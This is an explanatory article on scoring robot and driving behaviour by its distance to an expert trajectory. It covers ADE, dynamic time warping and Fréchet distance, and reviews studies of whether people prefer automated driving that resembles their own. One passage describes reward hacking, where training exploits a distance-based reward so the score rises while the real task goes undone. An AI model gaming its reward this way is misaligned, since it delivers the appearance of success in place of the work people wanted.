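# Distance to a Reference Behavior as a Proxy for Human Preference

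## Scoring behavior by its distance to an expert's

Engineers who build robots and self-driving cars often score a machine's motion by recording an expert doing the same task and computing the distance between the two records. A smaller distance means a better score. This method rests on an often unstated assumption that people will prefer behavior closer to the expert's. Whether they do depends on the task, how engineers compute the distance, and what they use the score for.

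### Six runs on a line

A *trajectory* is the time-ordered record of one run of a system, such as the positions of a car every tenth of a second, the joint angles of a robot hand, or the frames of a video. The *reference* is the expert's trajectory, or a set of them, to which other trajectories are compared. In driving, the reference is usually the path a vehicle took on the road. The expert need not be a person. For example, the recordings released in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which come from the robotaxi company Waymo, mix manual driving with driving by Waymo's automated system.

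A toy case shows most of what can go right or wrong. A robot must visit the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, in that order. The reference is (0, 1, 2), one point per step. Here are six runs, each six steps long.

| Run | Position at steps 1 to 6 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| On pace | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | Spends two steps at each point |
| Delayed | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 | Lingers at 0 and reaches 2 on the last step |
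| Offset | 0.3, 0.3, 1.3, 1.3, 2.3, 2.3 | Keeps the pace but stops 0.3 beyond every point |
| Slip | 0, 0, −1, 1, 2, 2 | Goes the wrong way for one step, then recovers |
| Stalled | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Reaches 1 early and stays there |
| Reversed | 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | Visits all three points in the wrong order |

Which of these would you prefer, and how would you rank the rest? It helps to decide before seeing any scores.

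On pace is an easy first choice. The others are harder to rank because their order depends on facts that the positions leave out. An offset of 0.3 ruins the job if the points are screw holes, but hardly matters if they are rooms to inspect. One step backward is harmless on an empty floor but serious at the top of a staircase. Stalled completed two of the three visits in the right order. Reversed touched all three points, but if order matters, it had only just made its first valid visit when time ran out. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same two failures in its counterexamples to show where popular distances fail.

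Measuring the distance between two trajectories requires two choices. One is the *ground cost*, the distance between a moment in one trajectory and a moment in the other. For a car, this could be the meters between two positions. For video, it is usually the difference between two lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the frames. On the line, the gap between two positions is enough.

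The other choice is the *alignment*, which determines which moments of one trajectory to compare with which moments of the other. The toy case requires this choice because the reference has three moments and each run has six. One could pair moments by elapsed time, matching steps 1 and 2 with the expert's 0, steps 3 and 4 with the expert's 1, and so on. One could let the pairing stretch, so that a slow run isn't penalized for being slow. Or one could ignore time order and compare only which places the robot visited and for how long. Real recordings raise the same problem. In one demonstration that Huey and colleagues use, a robot must grasp a stick and push a water bottle with it, and the expert pauses for a long while before picking up the stick. Pairing by elapsed time would penalize a learner for picking up the stick without the pause.

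Here, *metric* means the whole rule, including both the ground cost and the alignment. This is a loose use of the word, because a mathematical metric must satisfy the triangle inequality (that is, the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C). At least one of the most popular rules, dynamic time warping, violates this requirement.

### Demonstrations are at hand, ratings are not

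*Human preference* here means which of two behaviors people would choose if they saw or experienced both and knew the task. Researchers collect it as choices between pairs or as scores. They can then test any metric directly by taking pairs of trajectories with a known human choice and counting how often the metric gives the chosen one the higher score. *DriveJudge* (2026), which proposes grading driving with vision-language models, states this test as a formula.

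The main reason not to ask people every time is how long it takes. Tian and Goel (2025) measured this for simulated traffic in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*. Five participants ranked 500 pairs of scenes, taking an average of 0.7 seconds for a pair with one road user, 9.8 seconds for a pair with twenty, and 42.1 seconds for a pair with eighty. From these times, Tian and Goel estimate that one annotator would need about 633 days to rank all the pairs used in their training run. They call the timing study rough, but a factor of two either way would hardly change the conclusion.

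Carefully rating a single vehicle's driving is also slow. For each driving segment, Xu and colleagues had labelers watch the video, find the earliest frame in which the critical event was visible, and note why they chose it. Raters then picked three trajectories from about a dozen candidates and scored each from 0 to 10, deducting points for faults in safety, legality, reaction time, braking and efficiency.

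Demonstrations, by contrast, are usually already available. A model that learned from recorded driving comes with a large set of recordings, and computing a distance to them requires no annotator. The distance then serves as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. How good the proxy has to be depends on its purpose, and people use it for three rather different purposes.

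### Grading, ranking and training

**Grading a finished system** is the least demanding use of the metric. The behavior is already fixed, and the result is normally an average over many scenes, so a few misjudged scenes may do no harm unless the errors all lean the same way, which they can. The usual metric in driving is average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between two trajectories at the same times. Xu and colleagues object that it compares a plan with the one path in the log, although several others may have been reasonable. They also note that on nuScenes, an older driving dataset, extrapolating the car's past motion can score well without any camera images. In their survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) report that displacement metrics remain the dominant way to evaluate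 such models, despite mounting evidence that they correlate poorly with quality in closed-loop simulation, where a model's own actions affect what it faces next.

**Ranking candidate trajectories** is harder, because the metric has to correctly order runs of the same scene, which may all come from the same model and may all be passable. Tian and Goel sample 64 simulations per scene, label the 16 closest to the recorded traffic as preferred and the 16 farthest as unpreferred, and fine-tune the model on the resulting pairs. Any pair in the wrong order trains the model to prefer the worse run. Leaving out the middle 32 helps because it avoids most of the close comparisons.

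Ranking also depends on the quality of the reference. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use logs in which a human driver took over from an automated one. They train a scorer to pick the candidate trajectory with the lowest ADE to the one the car actually followed. But in the seconds before a takeover, the car's recorded behavior may be what made the driver intervene, and the driver's correction may have come too late. Ren and colleagues warn that matching the recording may not reliably reflect what is desirable there. For those moments, they cut the weight of the matching objective to a tenth and add a second objective that lowers the recorded trajectory's score relative to the alternatives.

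**Training on the distance as a reward** is the most demanding use of it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes a driving model whose only reward during reinforcement learning is minus the ADE, in meters, between its planned path and the expert's over 6.4 seconds. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) reward a small driving network at each time step for being close to the expert's position and speed at that time, while the other cars in the simulator replay their recorded movements. Huey and colleagues compute a reward for robot arms from one demonstration video.

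In this job, unlike the others, the metric must be right about behavior that nobody has looked at yet. Training finds runs that score well for any reason, including ones no one had in mind. *Reward hacking* is when the proxy rises while the thing people wanted stays flat or gets worse. Suppose the robot on the line were rewarded by a metric that ignores time order. The reversed run would then score exactly as well as the on-pace run, and training could settle on either. Tian and Goel cite the general principle, Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

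Canevaro and colleagues write that their reward is meaningful only near the expert's path, because once the car strays from it, the recorded traffic no longer fits what the car is doing. They therefore end the episode with a fixed penalty if the car leaves the drivable area, hits something, or drifts too far from the expert. A metric that ranks finished systems well may still fail as a reward, so its success at ranking is only weak evidence that it will work as one.

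### Looking human, being preferred, doing the job

This literature tends to blur three properties of a behavior: how much it resembles what a human would do, how much people like it, and whether it accomplishes the task. They are easy to separate in the line example. The on-pace, delayed and slip runs accomplish the task, the stalled and reversed runs fail, and whether the offset run succeeds depends on the tolerance. These outcomes don't show which of the successful runs people like best, or which run looks most like a person's.

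In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (2025), Guo, Chen and colleagues found that agents that behaved more like humans sometimes succeeded less often. They trained simulated robot hands with standard reinforcement-learning methods, and again with a restriction to short action sequences learned from human demonstrations. They scored similarity on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is as close as human runs are to one another. On a hammering task, a standard method called RLPD succeeded every time but scored −0.03 on similarity of the states it passed through. The restricted version scored 0.68 on similarity and succeeded 56 percent of the time. Another restricted agent scored 0.92 on similarity of actions but never drove the nail in.

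Guo and colleagues also showed videos to 19 evaluators, but asked them which run came from a human or looked more human, not which one they would want. The evaluators' written comments come closer to showing preference. RLPD reliably opened a door by pressing the handle with the back of the hand, and one evaluator complained that it had "opened the door rudely."

People can also prefer one successful run to another. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) compares robot runs derived from videos of human hands with runs that a person steered by remote control. Ten participants judged pairs of clips of successful runs from 11 tasks, without knowing which method had produced which clip. They favored the video-derived runs in about 70 percent of comparisons, and in 80 percent excluding ties. They had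 been instructed to favor reasonable behavior, motion that was stable, safe and repeatable, and suitability as training data, so a passenger or a houseguest might judge the runs differently.

The practice depends on a link between resemblance and preference. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive in a simulator and later ride through some of the same situations in four styles: their own (disguised), another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. On the whole, they preferred a style significantly more defensive than their own. They also tended to think the style they preferred was theirs. Preferred style correlated at 0.86 with perceived own style, which correlated at only 0.40 with actual own style. The sample was small, the simulator gave no sensation of motion, and preferences varied with the driving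 situation. But a later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), also found that only some participants preferred a style that mirrored their own, while most favored a passive style that adapts to traffic.

Basu and colleagues conclude that people can easily demonstrate how they drive but may be unable to demonstrate how they want to be driven. Driving that perfectly matches a person's own recorded driving can therefore differ from what that person would choose as a passenger.

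Much of the evidence papers offer for a distance measure concerns resemblance or task success, even when the word "preference" appears in the title. Tian and Goel call their measure a preference distance but test it mainly against a realism score, which rates how probable the recorded traffic is under the model's simulations. Their timing study also asked participants which scene was more realistic. They concede that the relation between their distance and human preference is not strictly monotonic, so a closer run can be less preferred. Other papers report improvements in task performance. Canevaro and colleagues give scores on nuPlan, a driving benchmark that combines progress, violations and comfort, and Ren and colleagues report a success rate that rose from 70.87 to 81.60 percent.

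Rahmani and colleagues note that "realistic" can mean matching the statistics of real traffic, reacting plausibly when another car does something new, or reproducing the log or the thinking behind it, and that these are distinct goals. None of these goals is the same as matching human preference. Even a test meant to measure preference may use labels that did not originate with people. In the 862 driving pairs that *DriveJudge* uses, the language model GPT-4 made the choices and humans then verified them.

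## When closeness to the expert implies that people will prefer it

Suppose one person judges runs of a task, and let U(x) be how good that person thinks run x is, on any scale where higher is better. Let R be the reference and d(x, R) the distance from x to R. Scoring by distance treats a small d as a sign of a high U. Whether that works depends on how U changes as runs get farther from R.

### A near-copy is nearly as good as the original

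One mild assumption already gives something useful. Suppose that each unit of distance from the reference costs at most L units of utility. Then

U(R) − U(x) ≤ L · d(x, R).

If L is 5 points per meter and a run stays within 0.1 meters of the expert's, the judge will score it at most half a point below the expert's. This maximum gap shrinks to zero as the distance does. But the inequality also holds when the expert drives badly, and then it only guarantees that a nearby run will score nearly as well as a bad one.

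Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this for machines that learn from demonstrations. Although they could drive, they didn't believe they could write down how much weight a good driver gives to speed, following distance, lane choice and everything else, so they left the weights unknown. They assumed only that the expert's reward at each moment is a weighted sum of known *features*, such as which lane the car is in or whether it has just hit something, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

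Add up each feature over a run, counting later moments for less, and average over many runs. This gives a list of totals, μ. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the value of a way of driving is exactly w · μ, where w is the list of weights. If the learner's totals lie within ε of the expert's, then

|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε.

This is the earlier bound with L equal to 1 and d equal to the distance between the two lists of totals. It holds for every permitted set of weights, so the learner doesn't need to find the right ones. Optimal-transport distances satisfy a similar bound when the judge's opinion is a sum over moments. Abbeel and Ng also showed that the number of demonstrations needed grows only a little faster than the number of features, but with the square of 1/ε.

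The guarantee depends on the list of features. If the true reward includes something the list leaves out, the learner can fall short by an amount proportional to the largest reward missed at any one moment, and those misses add up over a long task. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator shows how this can happen. They mention "not changing lanes too often" as something drivers care about, but their 15 features recorded only the car's current lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. A car that changed lanes every second could have nearly the same feature totals as one that changed lanes once.

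Their driving simulation also includes a poor expert. One of the two drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style that meant hitting as many cars as possible. The learned controller copied the nasty style faithfully and crashed slightly more than the demonstrator, with a collision total of 0.133 against 0.117.

### Ranking two imperfect runs

The bound compares a run with the reference, but people who use these metrics usually want to compare one run with another, and the bound can't rank two runs. If L is 5, a run at distance 1 loses at most 5 points and a run at distance 2 loses at most 10, but the second run might lose nothing and be the better one.

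A ranking needs a floor as well as a ceiling. Suppose that every departure from the reference also costs at least m per unit of distance:

m · d(x, R) ≤ U(R) − U(x) ≤ L · d(x, R).

If run A is at distance a from the expert and run B is at a larger distance b, then A loses at most L · a and B loses at least m · b. The distances alone guarantee that A beats B only if L · a is less than m · b, or equivalently, if a/b is less than m/L. If m is 1 and L is 5, B must be more than five times as far from the expert as A.

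This condition is demanding because it covers the worst case, so a metric can order most pairs correctly without meeting it. The last column below shows how often people would prefer the closer run if each run's cost per unit were drawn independently and uniformly from 1 to 5.

| Distances of A and B | A's possible loss | B's possible loss | Is A sure to win? | How often A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
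| 1 and 1.2 | 1 to 5 | 1.2 to 6 | No | 62% |
| 1 and 2 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 10 | No | 86% |
| 1 and 4 | 1 to 5 | 4 to 20 | No | 99% |
| 1 and 6 | 1 to 5 | 6 to 30 | Yes | 100% |

The metric predicts preference well when one run is several times closer to the expert than the other, but not much better than chance when the distances are similar. Candidates sampled from one model for the same scene will often have similar distances. Real errors also may not be independent. If a model always errs in the direction people dislike more, its runs will consistently be worse than their distances suggest.

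Abbeel and Ng's setting has no positive m. A learner that differs from the expert only in features with zero weight loses nothing, and one that differs in a direction the judge likes does better than the expert. Their theorem guarantees that a learner close enough to the expert will do nearly as well, but it doesn't justify ranking runs by distance.

### What the floor requires

The floor is the stronger of the two assumptions. If m is positive, the judge must like the reference better than every other run, so no other way of acting can be just as good. For m/L to be near 1, moving the same distance from the reference in different directions must lower the judge's rating by about the same amount.

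The judge doesn't have to think that the reference is perfect. Suppose a departure can earn a bonus of up to δ because the expert did something slightly wrong. Then A is sure to beat B only if L · a + δ is less than m · b. With m still at 1, L at 5, and δ at 1, a run at distance 1 is sure to beat only runs beyond distance 6, compared with 5 without the bonus. But a run at distance 0.1 is sure to beat only runs beyond 1.5, which is fifteen times as far, and a perfect copy is sure to beat only runs beyond 1. A small fault in the reference therefore matters most when comparing the best systems. A metric that separated crude models well can stop separating good ones without any sign of this in the scores.

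Some faults in the reference are larger. If a person steering a robot arm puts a cup down too hard, a run that puts it down gently is better than one that copies the reference, even though it is farther from it. Driving logs have the same problem in the seconds before a human takes over from the automation, so Ren and colleagues gave those seconds less weight.

The requirement that there be a single good way to act fails at any obstacle a car can pass on either side. Suppose the expert swerves 1.5 meters to the left around a box in the road. A run that swerves 1.5 meters to the right is just as safe, but at the box it is 3 meters from the expert's path. A run that drives straight into the box is 1.5 meters away. If the two swerves have the same shape, the crash has half the ADE of the safe swerve to the right. Recording several good ways to act and measuring the distance to the nearest one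 fixes this, provided the set covers what people would accept.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They wanted a model to drive more aggressively, which often meant overtaking a cyclist instead of following, but they found that displacement errors didn't show whether a plan overtook. Suppose the expert overtakes at 8 meters per second. After four seconds, a plan that overtakes at 12 meters per second is 16 meters ahead of the expert. A plan that stays behind the cyclist at 5 meters per second is about 12 meters behind the expert, so it has the smaller error even though it doesn't overtake.

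Li and colleagues asked five annotators to compare plans without knowing which model had made them, in 199 scenes where the original model had missed the requested style. The annotators rated the model tuned by reinforcement learning at least as good as the original in 75 percent of cases. ADE averaged over all the plans each model sampled also improved after tuning, falling from 1.49 to 1.12. But ADE is also commonly reported for just the best plan in each sample, and that figure rose from 0.77 to 0.88, so anyone who saw it alone would have concluded that tuning had made the model worse.

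The direction of a deviation from the expert matters most near other people. If the expert passes a pedestrian at 1 meter, a run half a meter closer leaves 0.5 meters and a run half a meter farther out leaves 1.5, but both have the same ADE. If the judge deducts 5 points for the first and 1 for the second, L/m is already 5, as in the worked example. A ratio that high may be common.

*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* compares two driving styles of a simulated car. When a truck approached, the car moved about 22 centimeters away from it in one style and held the center of the lane in the other. Passengers rated how relaxed they felt, with higher numbers meaning more relaxed. Oncoming traffic barely changed the average rating for the style that moved over (1.34 without it, 1.31 with it), but lowered the average for the style that held the center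 from 1.20 to 1.00. Most passengers noticed the different reactions to trucks only partly or not at all. The two styles also differed in cornering and acceleration, and neither moved toward the trucks, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the 22 centimeters. Still, if the reference had been the center of the lane, the more relaxing style would have scored worse for moving over.

### When the expert's path is the instruction

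Most of these worries disappear when the task is to reproduce the reference. If a robot has to trace a weld seam, copy a signature or follow a route that someone has described, the reference is what the judge asked for, so it is the best run by definition and there is no other good way to do the task. People who rate how well a robot's path follows a given route are judging closeness itself, though the metric may still weigh deviations differently than they do.

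In other tasks, the outcome is what matters, and U often has a different shape. Suppose a robot must put a peg in a hole with a tolerance of 1 millimeter. A run that ends 0.1 millimeters off and one that ends 0.9 millimeters off are equally good, though the first is nine times closer. A run that ends 1.1 millimeters off fails, though it is only 0.2 millimeters farther off than the second. Utility is flat up to the tolerance, so m is zero there, and then utility drops abruptly. The distance to the expert's final position is therefore useful only for determining which side of the drop a run is on, and only if somebody knows the tolerance.

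In 2004, Abbeel and Ng cited earlier work by Atkeson and Schaal, who had a robot arm follow a demonstrated trajectory and penalized it by the square of its deviation. Abbeel and Ng remarked that this method suits only problems where the task is to mimic the trajectory. It would fail on a highway, because the traffic is different every time.

Many jobs prescribe some choices and leave others open. A delivery robot may be required to use a particular corridor but be free to choose its pace and which side of a trolley to pass. Distance to a reference is a sensible measure for the choice of corridor, but using it for pace and passing side requires evidence that people prefer behavior closer to the reference.

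### Do people want their own driving back?

Driving researchers have directly tested one of these conditions, which is that the judge thinks the reference is near-best. They have people supply the reference by driving, then ask them to ride as passengers. The assumption that people want a car to drive in their own style is still common. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, starts from the premise that users would expect an automated car to drive much as they do.

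Basu and colleagues tried to hide from their 15 students whose driving was whose. The students first drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with 14 set situations. In a later session they rode through six of these, merged into four tasks. In a pilot, some people had recognized their own driving from the jitter that the simulator's steering and brakes caused, so the researchers changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed the recorded paths. They scored each drive's defensiveness from features such as the gap to the car ahead, the braking distance before a light and the speed in a turn, and compared each student's favorite style with the student's own.

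The favorites were more defensive on average (p = 0.012), but only nine of the 15 students preferred another style on at least one task, and the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On a third, which involved changing lanes around a slowing car, the difference was reversed because several students had driven more cautiously than the "defensive" car and then chose a car that left less room. One of them watched their own driving without knowing it and said that it left more room than they would have. The statistical test also treated about 60 choices from 15 people as independent, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

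The later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, had more participants and a better simulator, which moved with the car. Of the 42 participants, 32 finished and ten stopped because of motion sickness. The car controlled its own speed throughout, so the styles differed mainly in steering. The researchers secretly recorded each person's steering and played it back. On a ten-point scale, participants gave the passive style 8.3 for satisfaction, a car that held the center of the lane 7.9, their own replayed driving 7.0 and a sporty style 5.7. Only 18 percent clearly recognized the replay as theirs. But fewer than a third of participants had used a simulator more than rarely, and a replay includes every wobble of an unpracticed driver, which may explain some of its low rating.

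Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, avoided replays. Their 14 participants drove a simulated highway and then used on-screen controls to adjust an automated car until they were comfortable with it. Cautious and aggressive drivers alike settled on a car that was slower, smoother and more centered in the lane than their own driving, and that kept longer gaps. Not all of these differences reflect preference, because the controls didn't include how steadily the car held its lane, and an automated controller will probably do that better than a person at any setting. The lower speeds and longer gaps are stronger evidence of what the participants preferred.

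Other studies point the opposite way. In *Should my car drive as I do?*, Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016) recorded drivers overtaking on a two-lane highway, sorted the recordings into four styles, and had the same people return as users of an automated car. Most preferred their own style or a similar one. *Should my vehicle drive as I do?*, which used four prototype styles and 35 returning drivers, reports that many people liked their own style, though not in every situation, and that the great majority liked certain other styles. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, 20 drivers chose a comfortable speed of 99.0 km/h when they drove and 95.7 km/h when the car drove. The difference wasn't significant, and the two speeds were strongly correlated across drivers (0.89).

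These results conflict less than it seems. Even in Griesche and colleagues' study, every participant disliked styles with small safety margins and high acceleration. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023) also found a gap of about 3 km/h, the size that was too small to be significant among 20 drivers. Its 103 participants read short descriptions of car journeys and stated how fast they would drive and how fast they would want the car to go. The gap shrank as trust in automated cars rose. At a trust rating of 1 out of 5, the fitted line puts people's preferred speed almost 8 km/h below their own, and at 5 the two speeds are about equal. Trust explained only about 15 percent of the variation, and the journeys were imagined. But the pattern fits the rest of the evidence fairly well: many people want something like their own driving, made more cautious by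 an amount that varies with the person and the situation.

This is a mixed result for anyone using distance to a person's own driving as a proxy for preference. Fast drivers tend to want faster cars than slow drivers do, so a demonstration carries some information about preference. But the difference between how people drive and how they want the car to drive seems to depend on trust, road and traffic, so no single adjustment to the reference will correct for it. Some preferences don't concern the trajectory at all. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing*, drivers preferred a system whose lane changes looked quite unlike theirs, apparently because they didn't have to intervene.

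Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, call the evidence on whether people prefer their own driving style inconclusive. They also object that researchers who personalize driving usually check how well a model copies the driver without asking whether the driver is happier. Their system learns from the pedal presses drivers use to correct the car's speed while it is driving. It treats each correction as late and too large, so on the next trip it applies the correction earlier and moves only halfway from the car's original speed to the one the driver produced.

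Of 43 people who tried the modified system in a simulator, 40 rated its speeds above those of the unmodified system. But everyone used the unmodified system first, and no version copied the corrections exactly, so the study can't show that going halfway toward the corrections is better than copying them.

In most driving datasets, the reference is a stranger's driving. Basu and colleagues included another participant's driving among their four styles, but they analyzed how each student's favorite style compared with the student's own. Only passengers' ratings of a fleet's logged path and its alternatives can show whether passengers would rank the logged path first.

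## Distances that respect time order: displacement error, dynamic time warping and Fréchet

A distance that compares the wrong moments can give misleading scores even when the reference is exactly what people want. Most distances for recorded motion match moments in time order. They differ in whether they let one recording stretch to fit the other, and in whether they add up the gaps between matched moments or keep only the largest.

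### Comparing positions at the same clock times

Displacement error pairs each moment of a run with the reference's position at the same time. If x_t is the run's position at step t, r_t is the reference's, and there are T steps, then

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖x_t − r_t‖.

*Final displacement error* (FDE) is the distance at the last step only, ‖x_T − r_T‖. ADE needs a reference position for every step. In the line example, the natural choice is to repeat each reference point for two steps, which gives (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2).

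The delayed run is one unit behind that reference at steps 3 and 5, so its ADE is 2/6, or 0.33. The slip run is two units off at step 3 and matches the reference at every other step, which also gives 0.33. ADE does not distinguish being late from going the wrong way. If the delayed run had waited at 0 for one more step, its ADE would have risen to 0.5, the same as that of the stalled run, which never reaches the last point.

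At driving speeds, lateness can dominate ADE. A car that follows the expert's path exactly at 10 meters per second, but half a second late, is 5 meters behind at every step, so its ADE is 5 meters. A car that keeps perfect time but drives 2 meters too far to the left, perhaps into oncoming traffic, has an ADE of 2 meters. Splitting each gap into a part along the road and a part across it separates lateness from sideways error. The right weight for each part depends on the scene, since half a second may matter a great deal at a merge and not at all on an empty road.

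Many models propose several trajectories for the same scene. Researchers then often report *best-of-K* ADE, also written minADE, which is the ADE of whichever of the K proposals lies closest to the reference. If the expert swerved left around a box and a model proposes one swerve to each side, averaging the two errors instead would penalize the model for a sensible alternative. Best-of-K is a fair check of whether the forecasts covered what happened when the task is to forecast what another car will do.

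Best-of-six ADE is a poor measure of a system that has to act, because picking the closest proposal requires the reference, which a car on the road doesn't have. Suppose one model proposes all six runs from the line example, and another proposes the offset run six times. The first has a best-of-six ADE of 0 and the second has 0.3. But the first model's average ADE is 0.47, and two of its six proposals fail the task. If there is no way to identify the first model's good proposals without the reference, the second model is the safer choice wherever an offset of 0.3 is tolerable.

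Drawing more samples also improves the score without improving the model. If each proposal has a one in ten chance of being close to the reference, the chance that at least one of 20 is close is 88 percent. Best-of-K scores are therefore comparable only at the same K, and even then they can move in the opposite direction from the average, as they did for Li and colleagues' tuned driving model. The ADE of the one trajectory a planner would have driven is more useful for evaluating it.

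### Letting time stretch

Dynamic time warping (DTW) came out of speech recognition, where two people can say the same word at different and uneven speeds. Sakoe and Chiba (1978), in *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition*, set out the conditions that an alignment of two recordings should meet. Three of them define DTW as people now use it:

- The alignment pairs the first moment of one recording with the first of the other, and the last with the last.
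- It never goes backward in either recording.
- It never skips a moment in either, though it can pair one moment with several.

DTW is the smallest total ground cost over all alignments that meet these conditions. There are far too many alignments to try one by one, but a table makes that unnecessary. Let δ(r_i, q_j) be the ground cost between moment i of the reference and moment j of the run, and let C(i, j) be the cheapest way to align the first i moments of one with the first j of the other. The last pair in that alignment is (i, j), and only three pairs can come just before it, so

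C(i, j) = δ(r_i, q_j) + min{ C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1) }.

C(0, 0) starts at 0 and every other border cell starts at infinity, which forces the alignment to begin by pairing the first moments of the two sequences. The DTW distance is the value in the last cell.

This is the full table for the stalled run, with the reference (0, 1, 2) down the side and the run's six positions across the top.

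| Reference | Step 1: at 0 | Step 2: at 1 | Step 3: at 1 | Step 4: at 1 | Step 5: at 1 | Step 6: at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

In the bottom cell under step 2, the gap between 2 and 1 is 1, and the neighboring cells hold 0 (above), 1 (diagonally up and left) and 3 (to the left). Adding the smallest of these, 0, to the gap gives the cell a value of 1. The bottom right cell holds the DTW distance, which is also 1. The alignment that gives this distance pairs the run's 0 with the expert's 0, all five of the run's 1s with the expert's 1, and the last of those 1s with the expert's 2 as well.

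The number of cells in the table is the product of the two sequence lengths, so the computation grows quadratically with length. Two plans of 64 steps need 4,096 cells, which take little time to fill. Two videos of 1,000 frames need a million, and filling each one requires comparing two lists of image features.

Sakoe and Chiba also limited how far the alignment could stretch. A *window* of length r allows moment i to pair with moment j only if i and j differ by at most r. In their tests on spoken Japanese digits, r was 6 samples, or 108 milliseconds. When both recordings have the same number of steps, a window of zero allows no stretching, and DTW equals ADE times the number of steps. Widening the window moves the measure from there toward unrestricted DTW. The delayed run's distance from the paced reference is 2 with a window of zero and 0 with a window of one. The window therefore determines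 how late a run may be before lateness counts against it.

They also limited the slope, because otherwise a brief consonant in one recording can match an entire steady vowel in the other. Similarly, in robotics, a single frame of a closed gripper could match the whole stretch in which the expert held the object.

DTW isn't a true metric, because it breaks the triangle inequality. Suppose run A stays at 0 for three steps, run C stays at 1 for three steps, and run B is the two-step run (0, 1). All of A's 0s can pair with B's 0, so the only mismatch is between A's last 0 and B's 1, and the distance is 1. B and C are also 1 apart, by the same reasoning. But every pairing between A and C adds 1 to the distance, and there are at least three pairings, so A and C are 3 apart, when the triangle inequality would allow at most 2. If B is the expert, both A and C are close to the expert but far from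 each other. This does no harm when runs are only scored against one reference, but it can cause errors in clustering and search software that skips comparisons by assuming the inequality holds.

### The largest gap instead of the sum

The Fréchet distance is usually explained with a man walking a dog, where the man follows one curve and the dog follows the other. Both may change speed, but neither may turn back. The distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets them both finish. Maurice Fréchet defined it in 1906, and Helmut Alt and Michael Godau brought it into computational geometry in the early 1990s with an exact algorithm for curves made of straight segments.

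Most people who compute it for recorded motion use a simpler version from Eiter and Mannila (1994), in *Computing Discrete Fréchet Distance*. It considers only the recorded points and uses the same kind of alignment as DTW, but it scores an alignment by its largest gap. The distance is the smallest achievable largest gap:

F(R, Q) = min over alignments of max δ(r_i, q_j).

The table works as before, with a maximum in place of the addition:

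F(i, j) = max{ δ(r_i, q_j), min{ F(i−1, j), F(i, j−1), F(i−1, j−1) } }.

Eiter and Mannila proved that this discrete version satisfies the triangle inequality and noted that DTW, which replaces the maximum with a sum, does not. They also proved that the discrete distance is never smaller than the continuous one and exceeds it by at most the longest gap between neighboring points on either curve. A car moving at 20 meters per second and recorded ten times a second leaves a point every 2 meters, so the discrete distance could overstate the continuous one by up to 2 meters. Adding points along the straight lines between the recorded ones reduces this error.

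Computing the Fréchet distance again takes quadratic time. Bringmann proved in *Why walking the dog takes time* that no algorithm can do substantially better unless the strong exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, is false.

If the alignment no longer has to respect order, the Fréchet distance becomes the *Hausdorff distance*, which is the largest distance from any point on either curve to the nearest point on the other. *Fréchet distance* (Har-Peled, 2024) explains that this works badly for curves because it treats each point on its own, so two curves that cover the same area in very different ways can have a small distance between them.

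A small Fréchet or Hausdorff distance limits how far a run strays from the expert's path at any point, which a small average distance does not. If the expert stayed at least 50 centimeters from every fixed obstacle, and a run's path is within 20 centimeters of the expert's by either measure, the run stayed at least 30 centimeters from all of them. A run with an average gap of 20 centimeters could still have hit an obstacle.

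### How the six runs score

ADE and FDE in this table use the paced reference, and the others use (0, 1, 2).

| Run | ADE | FDE | DTW | Fréchet | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On pace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offset | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Slip | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stalled | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed | 1.33 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

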